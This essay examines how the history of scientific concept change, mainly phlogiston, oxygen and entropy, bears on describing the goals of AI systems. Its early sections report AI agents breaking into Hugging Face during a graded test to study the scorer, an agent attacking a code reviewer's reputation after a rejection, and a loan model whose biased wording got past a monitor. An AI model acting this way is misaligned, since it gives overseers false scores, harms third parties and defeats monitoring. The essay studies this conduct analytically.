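# Conceptual change in science and the naming of unfamiliar AI goals

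## Why might an AI system's goal have no name yet?

Goal attribution means explaining and predicting what a system does by saying what it is trying to bring about. People do this with one another, with dogs and with chess programs, and researchers now do it with AI systems. The makers of these systems never wrote the systems' goals down. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and people have to work out afterwards what, if anything, it ended up aiming at. They use concepts they already have, such as curiosity, obedience or wanting to win. The history of science gives some reason to doubt that existing concepts will always be enough. Chemists could not describe burning correctly until they had the concept of oxygen, and other scientists had to develop the concepts of entropy and the gene. The right description of an AI system's goal may also need a concept that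 nobody has yet.

A recent case shows how people now try to describe an AI system's goals. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test graded by an automated program called a scorer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated why they did it. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how the scorer worked, and less by wanting to steal answers.

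That judgement rests on a lot of reading, much of it done by AI systems. METR had them read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour and label the motives each agent expressed. They found interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and interest in task solutions or private records of other runs in 89, so at least 86 showed both. Asked to pick one main motive per agent, they chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want those records for something other than the solution, and that they had no time to check the labels in detail. These difficulties arose even though the evidence was unusually good, as the transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the running notes that such systems write while they work.

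Both candidates are familiar human motives. Any teacher has met pupils who want to know how the examiner marks and pupils who want the answers. The other labels on METR's list, such as opportunistic exploration and helping one's peers, are just as ordinary. The tally would look much the same whether the agents had ordinary motives or the reviewers, human and AI, had no other kind to suggest.

### What goal attribution involves

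Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the reasoning in terms of what an agent wants, believes and does. Someone who knows two of these can usually make a fair guess at the third. For example, a hungry dog that has noticed an unattended plate of food will probably go for it. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief or desire to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour.

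Observers of animals start with a rough idea of what animals want (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations) and can infer beliefs from behaviour. With a language model, they are unsure of both the wants and the beliefs, and Smith and colleagues call attribution in that case "very underdetermined". One possibility is that the model wants to reduce its training loss, the error score that training drives down. Smith and colleagues doubt that this is a goal in the relevant sense. One could equally say that every animal aims to maximise its genetic fitness, even though no animal thinks about that.

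Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method fills the gap.

### Why conduct leaves the goal open

Evidence underdetermines a conclusion when other conclusions fit it equally well. A toy example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows how this happens with goals. An agent in a simulated world earns reward by eating apples, and shields protect it from monsters. While there are monsters, an agent that always prefers shields to apples behaves much the same as one that prefers shields only when monsters are present. Trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters after 25 steps. From then on, the first agent would still go for shields, which no longer protect it from anything, while the second would go for apples. Agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience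 of that situation. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced it, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

The short training contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, since the agent got rewards for some apples and never for a shield. But an agent with the wrong goal would still have scored well, so training left the wrong goal in place.

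*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the general case. Developers train an agent to maximise a reward *R*. In a changed environment, the agent earns little of *R* but still acts capably and appears to be maximising a different reward, *R′*. This failure calls for a different response than simple incompetence in new surroundings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world would help an agent that plans badly, but could make matters worse if the agent plans well towards the wrong goal.

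The word "appears" in the definition of *R′* is an important qualification, though. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concluded that nobody could show conclusively at the time that the reported cases involved a learned goal of this sort.

A natural way to tell candidate goals apart is to put the agent in a situation where they would lead to different behavior. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, which had to find its way across a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in every run. An agent that wanted only to reach the square would do this, but so would one that also liked collecting keys. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which no longer had any use. An agent that cared only about the square would have had no reason to fetch the key, and a determined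 key collector would have picked it up nearly every time. GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Neither simple description fits these results well. "Easily distracted by keys" fits better and may be all that is going on, but it describes the results more than it explains them.

In principle, enough experiments of this kind could identify an agent's goal under conditions that Arghal and colleagues list: the observer sees everything and can design new environments at will, and the agent maximises its goal perfectly and keeps the same goal in each one. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. An agent with an unintended goal might also behave well during a test because good behaviour served that goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds, in a mathematical analysis, that even if a system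 is assumed to be competent and optimal, its observed behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment. Where researchers do check the goals or beliefs they attribute to an agent, they have usually specified the real ones themselves. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), for instance, a model infers the desires and beliefs of simulated agents from their movements, and the researchers can verify its answers because they know the agents' real desires and beliefs.

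Looking inside the system helps to some extent. An internal representation is a pattern of numerical activity inside a neural network that carries information the network uses. Researchers read these patterns with probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled examples to predict a property from the activity. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a coarse map from the grid-world agent, showing its position and the goal's location, along with plans several moves long. But whoever trains a probe has to choose a property, such as distance to the goal square, and label the examples, so they must already have a concept of that property.

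### Goals that nobody has put on the list

All of these methods compare candidates, and somebody has to supply the candidates. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make the difficulty vivid with a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. Does it want this piece, or would any cheese do? Is it just staving off hunger? Would it go for cheese that it could only eat later? Take any description of the goal, add one more condition, and the result is a slightly different goal that fits the same run through the maze. Existing methods, whether they study behaviour or internal states, assume that someone can enumerate the possible goals and specify them well enough to test. (Rajcic and Søgaard go on to deny that goal-directedness can be an objective measure at all, which is a separate doubt about the concept of a goal itself.)

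The mouse's possible goals are endless, but we can state each one in plain English. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines how analysts might use public information to spot AI systems that have escaped human control, raises a more troubling possibility. Such analysts normally reconstruct an adversary's goals from ideology, money or geopolitics, but an AI agent's conduct might make perfect sense given its own objective and still be opaque to them. The paper's example is an agent that was told to get its code accepted and responded to a rejection by trying to damage the reviewer's reputation. This is a weak example of opacity, because anyone can state the goal and people have attacked critics' reputations before. The analysts were surprised that software would do it. The general claim could still be right, but a case that supported it would need an explanation that did not immediately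 make sense once given.

The best-known version of the underlying worry is the problem of unconceived alternatives, which the philosopher Kyle Stanford set out in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept an explanation because they have ruled out all the others they could think of. This works only if they thought of the true one. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, pairs this with the physicist Pierre Duhem's older question of whether anyone would ever dare to say that no other hypothesis is imaginable. Stanford argued from history that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they accepted, and that present scientists are probably in the same position. The *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* notes that he drew on the history of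 biology, whereas philosophers had mostly used examples from physics in this debate. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) denies that history gives evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in particular fields, but grants that defenders of current theories still have to show that there are probably none.

Stanford's argument applies only partly to AI goals. He could draw on a long record of abandoned theories, but goal attribution for AI systems is only a few years old and has very few settled answers. Nobody can therefore say how often past attributions were wrong because the true goal was not among the candidates considered. As with scientific theories, though, people can only choose among the goals they have thought of. METR's 60% and 30%, for example, are shares of agents sorted among motives that somebody had already proposed.

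A hypothesis can be missing from the list because nobody has yet combined the familiar concepts it requires. More time or a more imaginative colleague may fix this. A hypothesis can also be missing because stating it requires a concept that nobody has. This is a harder special case of Stanford's problem, since no amount of rearranging the existing vocabulary will produce the hypothesis.

### A missing word, a missing concept, a mistaken classification

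A few terms from philosophy help to say what might be missing. A concept is a way of grouping or measuring things that a thinker can use in thought and inference, whether or not a word for it exists. The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "metal" includes every piece of copper, iron and tin. Reference is the relation between a term and the thing in the world that it picks out, as "Mars" picks out one planet. A kind term, like "metal", sorts things into classes about which people can state laws, such as the law that metals conduct electricity. A taxonomy is the whole system of kind terms that a theory uses, including which kinds contain or exclude others. For example, every whale is a mammal, and no mammal is a fish.

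Saying that an AI system's goal has no name might only mean that there is no single word for it. English has no single word for a mother's brother, but English speakers can say "mother's brother" and draw all the same conclusions. Similarly, no everyday noun covers "wanting to find out how one's examiner marks", but readers understand the phrase and can predict roughly what an agent with that motive would do next. A new word would be shorter but wouldn't add to what people can think. Nothing in METR's account of motive clearly requires more than a descriptive phrase like this one.

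When people lack a concept and not just a word, they have to learn new distinctions before any description will help them. Chess players use the word "zugzwang" for a position in which a player would be fine if it were not their turn, because every available move makes things worse. A chess player who has never heard the word will understand that definition at once, but someone who has never seen chess must first learn how the pieces move and what makes one position worse than another. So whether a word or a concept is missing depends on the listener. With an AI goal, the worry is that everyone might lack the concept. Suppose a system reliably brings about certain situations that look unrelated to every human observer. The observers could accurately list all the situations seen so far, but they could not use the list to predict whether the system would seek out the next one.

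Sometimes, though, the problem is a term that people already have. Naturalists once counted whales as fish, and describing a whale as "a fish that breathes air and suckles its young" added detail without correcting the error. In 1758 Carl Linnaeus classified whales as mammals, and zoologists had to drop the old sense of "fish" as more or less anything that lives in the sea. "Deception" may turn out to be a similar term when applied to AI systems. Smith and colleagues point out that it covers a stick insect's camouflage, an opossum playing dead and a poker player's bluff. They also describe a model that learned, while assessing loan applications, to summarise applicants of certain nationalities in more critical language, which got its bias past a monitor. That might be a plan to conceal something or a trained reflex with no plan behind it, and they think it far from obvious that reflexes and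 plans have much in common inside a model. If they have little in common, asking whether the loan model was deceptive is like asking what sort of fish a whale is, and better evidence will not answer the question until someone redraws the categories. When such a revision spreads through a whole taxonomy, there may be no common set of concepts into which both the old and new systems can be translated without loss. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend called this incommensurability.

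## How did chemists come to speak of oxygen instead of phlogiston?

The change from phlogiston to oxygen is a standard example of a revision that spreads through a whole taxonomy. In 1770 nearly all European chemists explained burning as the escape of a substance called phlogiston. By 1800 most explained it as combination with oxygen and had renamed many substances. Thomas Kuhn returned to the episode repeatedly in his work on scientific revolutions, and the philosopher Paul Thagard later modelled how chemists moved from one system to the other. The two sides worked with much the same substances and repeated each other's experiments, so it is easier than usual to separate their disagreements about facts from their differences over concepts.

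### What phlogiston explained

Georg Ernst Stahl, a German physician and chemist, developed the phlogiston theory around 1700. He held that everything that can burn contains phlogiston and gives it off, along with heat and light, when it burns. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so it seemed to be nearly pure phlogiston.

Stahl extended this to metals. Most metals, after long heating in air, turn into a dull powder that chemists called a calx. Stahl regarded this as slow burning, in which the metal loses its phlogiston and the calx remains. In his account, smelting reverses the process. When a smelter heats a calx with charcoal, phlogiston passes from the charcoal into the calx and turns it back into metal. Stahl illustrated this with molten tin, which grows a skin of ash that turns back into tin when a little oil, resin or tallow is stirred in. All three burn, so he could say that they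 contained phlogiston and had supplied it to the ash.

He could also explain why a flame dies in a closed vessel. He thought that air can absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston, and that plants remove it from the atmosphere. According to the theory, metals resemble one another more than their calxes do because all metals contain phlogiston, which makes them shiny and malleable, and calxes lack it. Modern chemists still group burning, calcination and breathing together and treat smelting as the reverse process, but they explain the grouping differently.

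### Why a calx weighs more than its metal

A metal that has lost something ought to weigh less. In fact a calx weighs more than the metal it came from, and some chemists knew this long before Stahl. Jean Rey, a French physician, put the extra weight down to absorbed air in 1630. Robert Boyle thought that particles of fire passed through the glass and lodged in the metal. Stahl rejected Boyle's explanation and offered several of his own, one of which was that a calx is denser than its metal. (It is less dense, as Boyle already knew.)

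In 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, a French lawyer and chemist, showed that metals in general gain weight in this way, so chemists could no longer treat the gain as peculiar to a few metals. He suggested that phlogiston is lighter than air and so buoys a metal up. A few chemists thought that phlogiston rises by its own nature. But Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010), agrees with the philosopher Philip Kitcher that defenders of phlogiston also had a far more reasonable reply. They could accept that a metal absorbs something from the air and still hold that it also gives off phlogiston.

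### A gas from red mercury calx

Mercury calx, a red powder, is unusual because heat alone, without charcoal, turns it back into metal. On 1 August 1774 Priestley, an English clergyman and experimenter, heated some by focusing sunlight through a lens twelve inches across. The powder was in a vessel filled with mercury and turned upside down in a basin of mercury, so that any gas released would collect without mixing with air. The powder gave off a gas that water did not absorb, and a candle burned in it with a strikingly bright flame. By 1775 Priestley judged the gas five or six times better than common air for breathing and for keeping things alight.

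Priestley called the new gas "dephlogisticated air" because of how he already understood burning and breathing. He believed that both add phlogiston to air, and that air full of phlogiston supports neither. He reasoned that a gas that supports both unusually well must start with very little phlogiston. He also tested the goodness of air by mixing it with "nitrous air" (now nitric oxide) and seeing how far the mixture shrank. The mixture shrank more with the new gas than with common air, and Priestley took this to mean that the new gas had more room for the phlogiston in the nitrous air.

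Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, point out that the name "dephlogisticated air" did not fit the experiment that first produced the gas. On Stahl's theory, mercury calx becomes mercury by taking in phlogiston. If the calx had taken phlogiston from ordinary air, it would have left dephlogisticated air behind, but the vessel contained no air at the start.

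Making oxygen did not by itself give Priestley or Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary who made it independently, the concept of oxygen. Priestley had named the gas and knew a good deal about what it did, but he still thought of it as air in an especially good condition, much as someone might think of dry air as air with the damp removed. He lacked the idea of a separate ingredient of air that combines with other things and adds its weight to theirs. Scheele called the gas "fire air" and thought that it joined with phlogiston to produce heat.

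### How Lavoisier's account changed between 1772 and 1783

Antoine Lavoisier, a French chemist and tax official, came to the same gas by studying why some substances gain weight when burned or calcined. In November 1772 he left a sealed note with the Academy of Sciences in Paris. In it he reported that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn because they take up a great deal of air, and he conjectured that metals gain weight in the same way. By 1774 he had calcined metals in closed vessels and found that the weight they gained roughly matched the weight of air that disappeared. He did not yet know what kind of air the metals had taken up.

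Priestley visited Paris that October and told Lavoisier about the gas from mercury calx. Lavoisier's *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals* exists in two versions. In the version he read to the Academy at Easter 1775, he took the gas to be common air. In the revised version, published in 1778, he called what combines with metals "the healthiest and purest part of air".

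This small change of wording altered how chemists described air. They had treated common air as one substance that could be in better or worse condition, and now they treated it as a mixture in which only one component took part in burning.

Lavoisier set out a general theory of combustion in 1777. He held that burning and calcination both combine a substance with pure air and release what he called matter of fire. He added that substances become acids when they burn, except for metals, which become calxes. Sulphur gives vitriolic acid (now sulphuric acid), phosphorus gives phosphoric acid, and charcoal gives "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), which chemists also counted as an acid. By the end of the decade he was calling the active ingredient the *principe oxygine*, from Greek words for "acid" and "producing".

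Lavoisier's theory persuaded few people for several years, partly because of hydrogen, which chemists called inflammable air. Hydrogen bubbles off when iron or zinc dissolves in dilute acid. Defenders of phlogiston said that the gas was phlogiston from the metal, or at least contained some. Lavoisier could not explain where it came from. Claude-Louis Berthollet, who later became one of his main allies, wrote in 1785 that he had defended phlogiston for as long as this remained unexplained. Lavoisier's theory also implied that burning hydrogen should produce an acid. He looked for the acid in 1777 and again in 1781–82 but found none.

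### Water stops being an element

In 1781 Henry Cavendish, a very precise English experimenter, exploded hydrogen with dephlogisticated air and got water, with no loss of weight. His question came directly from the phlogiston theory. He explains in *Experiments on Air* (1784) that he mainly wanted to find out why common air shrinks when things phlogisticate it, and what becomes of the missing air.

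Cavendish's assistant Charles Blagden told Lavoisier of the result in June 1783, and Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Chang notes that Lavoisier was at first repairing his theory after the fact, because he had expected an acid. But the conclusion also filled the gap that had bothered Berthollet, since it meant that when iron dissolves in dilute acid, the iron takes oxygen from the water and the hydrogen bubbles off.

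Lavoisier soon used the same idea against Priestley. In 1783 Priestley had heated lead calx in hydrogen, in an apparatus standing over water. The hydrogen disappeared and the calx became lead. Priestley concluded that the calx had absorbed the hydrogen, which must therefore be phlogiston. Lavoisier replied that oxygen had left the calx and joined the hydrogen to form water, and that Priestley could not have noticed the small amount produced because the apparatus already contained so much water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury and found water. He then adopted Cavendish's new version of the phlogiston theory, in which hydrogen is water with added phlogiston and Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" is water without its phlogiston.

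### One reaction in two vocabularies

The decomposition of mercury calx illustrates the disagreement between Lavoisier and Cavendish. Heating 21.66 g of the calx gives 20.06 g of mercury and 1.60 g of gas, which occupies a little over a litre at room temperature.

In Lavoisier's vocabulary, the calx is mercury combined with oxygen, and heat separates them. The weights of the mercury and oxygen add up directly to the weight of the calx (20.06 + 1.60 = 21.66). A modern chemist writes the reaction as 2HgO → 2Hg + O₂.

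In Stahl's vocabulary, the calx gains phlogiston and becomes mercury. Someone who ignored the gas would have to conclude that the added phlogiston weighed minus 1.60 g. Cavendish's version avoids a negative weight. For him, adding dephlogisticated air to a metal is equivalent to removing the metal's phlogiston and adding water, so the calx is mercury without its phlogiston, plus some water. When the calx is heated, phlogiston moves from the water to the mercury, leaving ordinary mercury and dephlogisticated air.

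If the phlogiston that moves from the water to the mercury weighs *p* grams, then before heating the calx contains 20.06 − *p* grams of dephlogisticated mercury and 1.60 + *p* grams of water, which makes 21.66 g in total. After heating there are 20.06 g of mercury and 1.60 g of gas, so the total is the same whatever *p* is. The weights also balance when the gas combines with hydrogen. Lavoisier says that 1.60 g of oxygen and 0.20 g of hydrogen make 1.80 g of water. Cavendish can say that the hydrogen consists of 0.20 − *p* grams of water and *p* grams of phlogiston, and that this phlogiston turns the other gas back into 1.60 + *p* grams of water, which also makes 1.80 g in total.

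Weighing could rule out a phlogiston theory that left out the gas, but these two experiments could not show whether Lavoisier or Cavendish was right. Cavendish himself wrote, in a passage that Chang quotes, that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment which of these opinions is the truest". However, Lavoisier could weigh every ingredient in these sums, while Cavendish never managed to measure *p*.

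### The new names of 1787, and Kirwan's surrender

In 1785 Lavoisier openly attacked phlogiston in *Reflections on Phlogiston*. He claimed to have deduced all his explanations from a single principle about pure air, and complained that every chemist now had their own version of phlogiston with whatever properties were convenient. Two years later he, Guyton, Berthollet and Antoine-François Fourcroy published a complete new system of chemical names.

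Chemists had named substances after their source, appearance or method of preparation, as with "oil of vitriol" and "spirit of salt". In the new system, each simple substance had one name, and compounds were named after their ingredients. Calx of mercury became oxide of mercury. Word endings showed proportions. Sulphuric acid contains more oxygen than sulphurous acid, and their salts are called sulphates and sulphites respectively. A chemist could now name a compound before anyone had made it. The names were also hard to use without accepting Lavoisier's view of what things consist of, since none of them included phlogiston.

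Some chemists resented the new names. According to Chang, the physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg was annoyed because he thought the French were using language to force a choice that nobody yet knew enough to make. As late as 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised the astronomer William Herschel to write "radiant heat" instead of Lavoisier's word "caloric", in case readers thought Herschel had adopted a system of chemistry he had probably never examined. Others took to the new names quickly. Joseph Black told Lavoisier in 1790 that his students in Edinburgh were adopting the system and beginning to use its names. Chang thinks the names did little to convert established chemists, who could see what they were for, but helped a good deal in training beginners.

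The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan gave phlogiston its most concrete form by identifying it with hydrogen. He accepted that metals absorb oxygen, but held that the oxygen usually joins with hydrogen already in the metal to make fixed air, which stays in the calx. This claim could be tested, but Kirwan could not produce an experiment in which hydrogen and oxygen clearly made fixed air, and without one he could not show that metals contain hydrogen. In 1791 he wrote that he was laying down his arms and abandoning phlogiston. Priestley defended it until he died in 1804.

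The table gives the nearest modern equivalents of some of the old terms.

| Old term | Nearest modern term | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Calx | Metal oxide | Stahl took it to be simpler than the metal |
| Dephlogisticated air, fire air | Oxygen | Both names presuppose phlogiston theories |
| Phlogisticated air | Nitrogen | Priestley at first thought that it differed from oxygen only in its phlogiston |
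| Inflammable air | Hydrogen | Sometimes carbon monoxide |
| Fixed air | Carbon dioxide | A good match |
| Dephlogisticated marine acid | Chlorine | An element, where the name suggests an altered acid |
| Phlogiston | None | Sometimes absence of oxygen, sometimes hydrogen, sometimes the carbon in charcoal |

No single replacement for "phlogiston" works throughout. Reading "gains phlogiston" as "loses oxygen" makes sense of smelting, but Kirwan thought he had collected phlogiston in a jar, and an absence of oxygen can't be collected. "Hydrogen" makes sense of Kirwan's claim and of chlorine's old name, "dephlogisticated marine acid", since marine acid (now hydrochloric acid) is a compound of hydrogen and chlorine. But phlogiston was supposed to be an ingredient of metals, and hydrogen is not. Later writers have suggested energy or electrons, because burning releases energy and a metal gives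 up electrons when it turns into an oxide. Neither suggestion fits Stahl's belief that charcoal is nearly all phlogiston.

### A name that outlived its theory

Lavoisier wrongly believed that all acids contain oxygen. Hydrochloric acid and prussic acid (hydrogen cyanide) contain none. He was so sure hydrochloric acid contained oxygen that he listed an undiscovered "muriatic radical" among the elements, meaning whatever would remain after the oxygen was removed. His allies renamed chlorine "oxygenated muriatic acid" for the same reason. Humphry Davy later argued successfully that chlorine is an element and that hydrochloric acid contains only chlorine and hydrogen.

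Lavoisier was also wrong about heat. In his theory, oxygen gas consists of an oxygen "base" and caloric, a weightless fluid of heat. Burning combines the base with the burning body and releases the caloric, which was supposed to explain why fires are hot. But gunpowder burns without oxygen gas around it, and charcoal gives off plenty of heat when it burns even though its product is also a gas. Lavoisier wrote that readers need not suppose caloric to be a real substance. Blumenthal and Ladyman see this as a serious attempt to keep his chemistry independent of any one theory of heat. Chang considers it common lip-service, because caloric fills the first chapter of Lavoisier's textbook and appears near the top of his table of elements.

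The word "oxygen" is therefore as inaccurate a description as "dephlogisticated air". Berthollet had seen the problem by 1789. He wrote that the name might be a misnomer if some acids contained no oxygen, but that chemists need not depend too closely on the etymology of words from dead languages.

His advice worked because little else in the new chemistry relied on the theory of acids. Blumenthal and Ladyman observe that wherever Lavoisier could show by experiment that an acid contained oxygen, his analysis of that acid did not depend on his views about acidity. Chemists could give up the idea that oxygen makes acids and still say that water, rust and mercury calx contain it in the same proportions. A phlogiston theorist who gave up phlogiston would have had to explain all these substances again.

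### Did "dephlogisticated air" refer to oxygen?

Priestley breathed some of his gas and reported that his chest felt light and easy for some time afterwards. He seems to have been describing the effects of oxygen, but he called the gas "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston, which does not exist. If the phrase refers to nothing, then none of his statements about dephlogisticated air were true, including the ones that any chemist could confirm. Researchers who name an AI system's goal before they understand it may one day have to ask whether their own early reports were true.

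Kitcher's answer is that different uses of the same words can refer to different things, depending on what the speaker chiefly means to talk about. When Priestley meant the stuff he had got from the red calx and had just inhaled, he referred to oxygen. When he meant whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air, he referred to nothing. An interpreter should choose the reading that makes best sense of what Priestley said, given what he believed and wanted. This lets Priestley have said many true things, while "phlogiston" itself still refers to nothing. (The philosopher Paul Churchland has suggested that "desire" may turn out to be a term like "phlogiston".)

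The philosopher Christina McLeish objects that there is no good way to sort the uses. Priestley thought that the gas in his vessel was air without phlogiston, and he usually meant both at once when he used the phrase, rather than switching between two meanings. An interpreter can always count a use as referring when that makes the statement true, but this uses the truth of Priestley's statements to determine what he meant, whereas Kitcher wanted to use what Priestley meant to explain why his statements were true. McLeish concludes that in such borderline cases the reasons for saying that a term referred are about as good as the reasons for saying that it did not, and she suggests that the term partly referred and partly failed to refer.

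This is a strong objection to sorting every use, but some uses still look clearer than others. Priestley could have taught a servant to fetch the jar of dephlogisticated air without explaining phlogiston, and the servant would have fetched oxygen. Sentences about what the gas was made of, on which Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed, are much harder to sort.

James Ladyman thinks little depends on the dispute over reference, though he allows that some of the phlogiston theory's terms may have referred. Before his papers with Blumenthal, he argued that the theory captured part of the real structure of the world. It correctly grouped burning, calcination and breathing together and treated the recovery of a metal from its calx as the opposite process. Chemists kept those relations when they changed their minds about what was moving and in which direction. The theory also got some of the structure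 wrong, treating metals as compounds and, in most versions, water as an element. Ladyman's argument therefore supports only the parts that later chemists kept, and someone in 1780 would have had trouble knowing which parts those were.

### Did chemists give up phlogiston too early?

In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang argues that philosophers have failed to explain why nearly all chemists suddenly adopted Lavoisier's chemistry because no such sudden change happened. He lists 24 people who resisted or hesitated. Some never gave up phlogiston, others looked for a compromise, and a younger group, which included Davy, learned Lavoisier's chemistry as students and then attacked it. The list is weaker evidence about the years after 1789 than it looks, because Macquer, Bergman and Scheele had all died by 1786. It also includes Berthollet, whose disagreement after 1789 was with the theory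 of acids. Even without these four, the list seriously weakens the claim that chemists converted quickly and unanimously.

Chang argues that historians list the failures of phlogiston without asking whether Lavoisier did better on the same points, or worse on others. Lavoisier was wrong about acids and heat, and Cavendish could explain the new experiments on water as well as Lavoisier could. In a later book Chang went further, arguing that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early and that it would have been worth developing alongside oxygen. This has some historical support. Around 1790, many chemists accepted oxygen to account for weights and kept phlogiston for what people would now call energy. In 1800 the first experiments on splitting water with an electric current led Johann Wilhelm Ritter to propose that hydrogen is water combined with negative electricity, which looks much like Cavendish's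 view with electricity in place of phlogiston.

Blumenthal and Ladyman agree that chemists did not all change their minds at once, but they assess the evidence differently. They compare the theories available in 1790–91 on the various gases, calcination, water, acids and heat, and find overwhelmingly in Lavoisier's favour. They put the turning point in 1785, which fits when many chemists changed sides. By then there was no longer a single phlogiston theory. A German chemist had already counted eight opinions about what phlogiston was, including an earth, a kind of fire and inflammable air, and Cavendish, Kirwan, Scheele and Priestley rejected important parts of one another's systems.

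Chang has a fair reply to part of this. Disagreement among the defenders of phlogiston does not show that any one of them was unreasonable, and Lavoisier's system was, unsurprisingly, simpler than all their theories combined. It is better to judge the best of those theories on its own. Chang chooses Cavendish's theory of 1784, in which he finds no contradiction.

Blumenthal and Ladyman point out that Cavendish gave two different accounts of what happens when a body gains oxygen. In 1784 he held that adding oxygen amounts to removing phlogiston and adding water. In 1785, when he made nitric acid from nitrogen and oxygen, he explained the result as if adding oxygen only removed phlogiston. Cavendish noticed the difference and said that one process would just give a more dilute acid than the other. He could have checked this by weighing the reactants and products, and he owned an excellent balance,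 but his papers report no such weighing for the acid. Blumenthal and Ladyman have the stronger argument here. Cavendish's theory explained water and mercury calx neatly, but it ran into trouble as soon as he extended it to acids. Lavoisier's theory of acids was also false, but chemists could drop it without changing his account of water.

Chang himself attributes phlogiston's failure to regain wide support to a slower change in what chemists wanted from an ingredient. Stahl's phlogiston was a "principle", something that gives its own character to whatever contains it, as a dye does. Over the eighteenth century chemists came to think of ingredients as building blocks, each with a weight that it keeps from one compound to the next. Lavoisier had only partly made this change, since he still thought that oxygen made things acid and caloric made them fluid. Later chemists discarded those two ideas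 but kept oxygen, which they could weigh, and most of them felt no need to bring back phlogiston.

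## How did entropy become a quantity with a name?

Entropy began as a ratio, heat divided by temperature, that came out equal on both sides of certain calculations about engines. Nobody has ever collected a sample of it, whereas Priestley had oxygen in a vessel before anyone had the right concept of oxygen. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius worked with the ratio for eleven years before he named the quantity he had built from it.

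### Carnot's engine and Joule's heat

In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, asked how much work an engine can get out of heat. In a steam engine, steam carries heat from the boiler to the cooler condenser. Carnot thought that this passage from hot to cold produced the work, much as falling water turns a mill wheel. He assumed that all the heat reached the condenser, just as all the water reaches the bottom of the fall. He wrote that nobody had ever disputed this, and that denying it would mean rejecting the whole theory of heat.

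In the 1840s James Joule, an English brewer and physicist, measured the heat produced by friction and other uses of mechanical force, and found it proportional to the work done. If work can turn into heat, then presumably heat can turn into work, and some of the heat should disappear inside the engine. The physicist William Thomson saw the conflict and added another difficulty. Heat can also pass from hot to cold by conduction, which produces no work. If work is equivalent to the passage of heat, conduction seems to destroy the work that the heat could have produced. Thomson still kept Carnot's principle, because he thought that physicists who gave it up would face innumerable other difficulties.

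Carnot had claimed that an engine needs heat to pass from a hot body to a cold one, and that the quantity of heat stays the same. In *On the Moving Force of Heat* (1850), Clausius noticed that Joule's results contradicted only the second claim. He dropped it and kept the first, which could still be true if some heat disappeared on the way. Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, remarked that Clausius and the Scottish engineer William Rankine reasoned much as Carnot had, but from a contrary axiom.

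This change also affected what physicists could mean by "heat". They had often assumed that the total heat in a body depended only on the body's present condition. Clausius showed that this could not be right. Heating a gas and then letting it expand takes more heat than letting it expand and then heating it to the same final temperature and size, because the hotter gas pushes harder and does more work as it expands. The gas ends up in the same condition either way, so its condition doesn't determine how much heat went in.

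### A common scale for two kinds of change

An engine turns some heat into work and passes some heat from a hot body to a cold one. A reversible engine is an ideal one that can undo both changes by running backwards, using up work and moving heat from cold to hot. Since each change can cancel the other, Clausius thought that they must have equal values on some common scale. He worked out the scale in an 1854 memoir, which he later reprinted in *The Mechanical Theory of Heat*.

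Clausius started from the principle that heat never passes from a colder to a warmer body unless something else changes too. (A refrigerator moves heat that way, but it uses work.) Suppose two reversible engines turn the same amount of heat into work, but one passes less heat from the hot body to the cold one. If that engine ran forwards and the other backwards, the work would cancel and the only result would be some heat moved from cold to hot, which he had ruled out. So all reversible engines working between the same temperatures must use heat in the same proportions, whether they run on steam, air or anything else.

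Clausius wrote the value of producing a quantity of heat *Q* from work, at temperature *t*, as *Q* × *f*(*t*). He did not yet know what the function *f* was. He then showed that passing *Q* from one temperature to another has the same value as turning it into work at the first temperature and back into heat at the second. This let him use the same function for both kinds of change. He wrote *f*(*t*) as 1/*T*, so that heat produced from work had the value *Q*/*T*, and heat passing from *T*₁ to *T*₂ had the value

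*Q*(1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁).

He said what *T* probably was only at the end of the memoir. Using an assumption about how gases absorb heat when they expand, he identified it as temperature measured from absolute zero, about 273 degrees Celsius below the freezing point of water.

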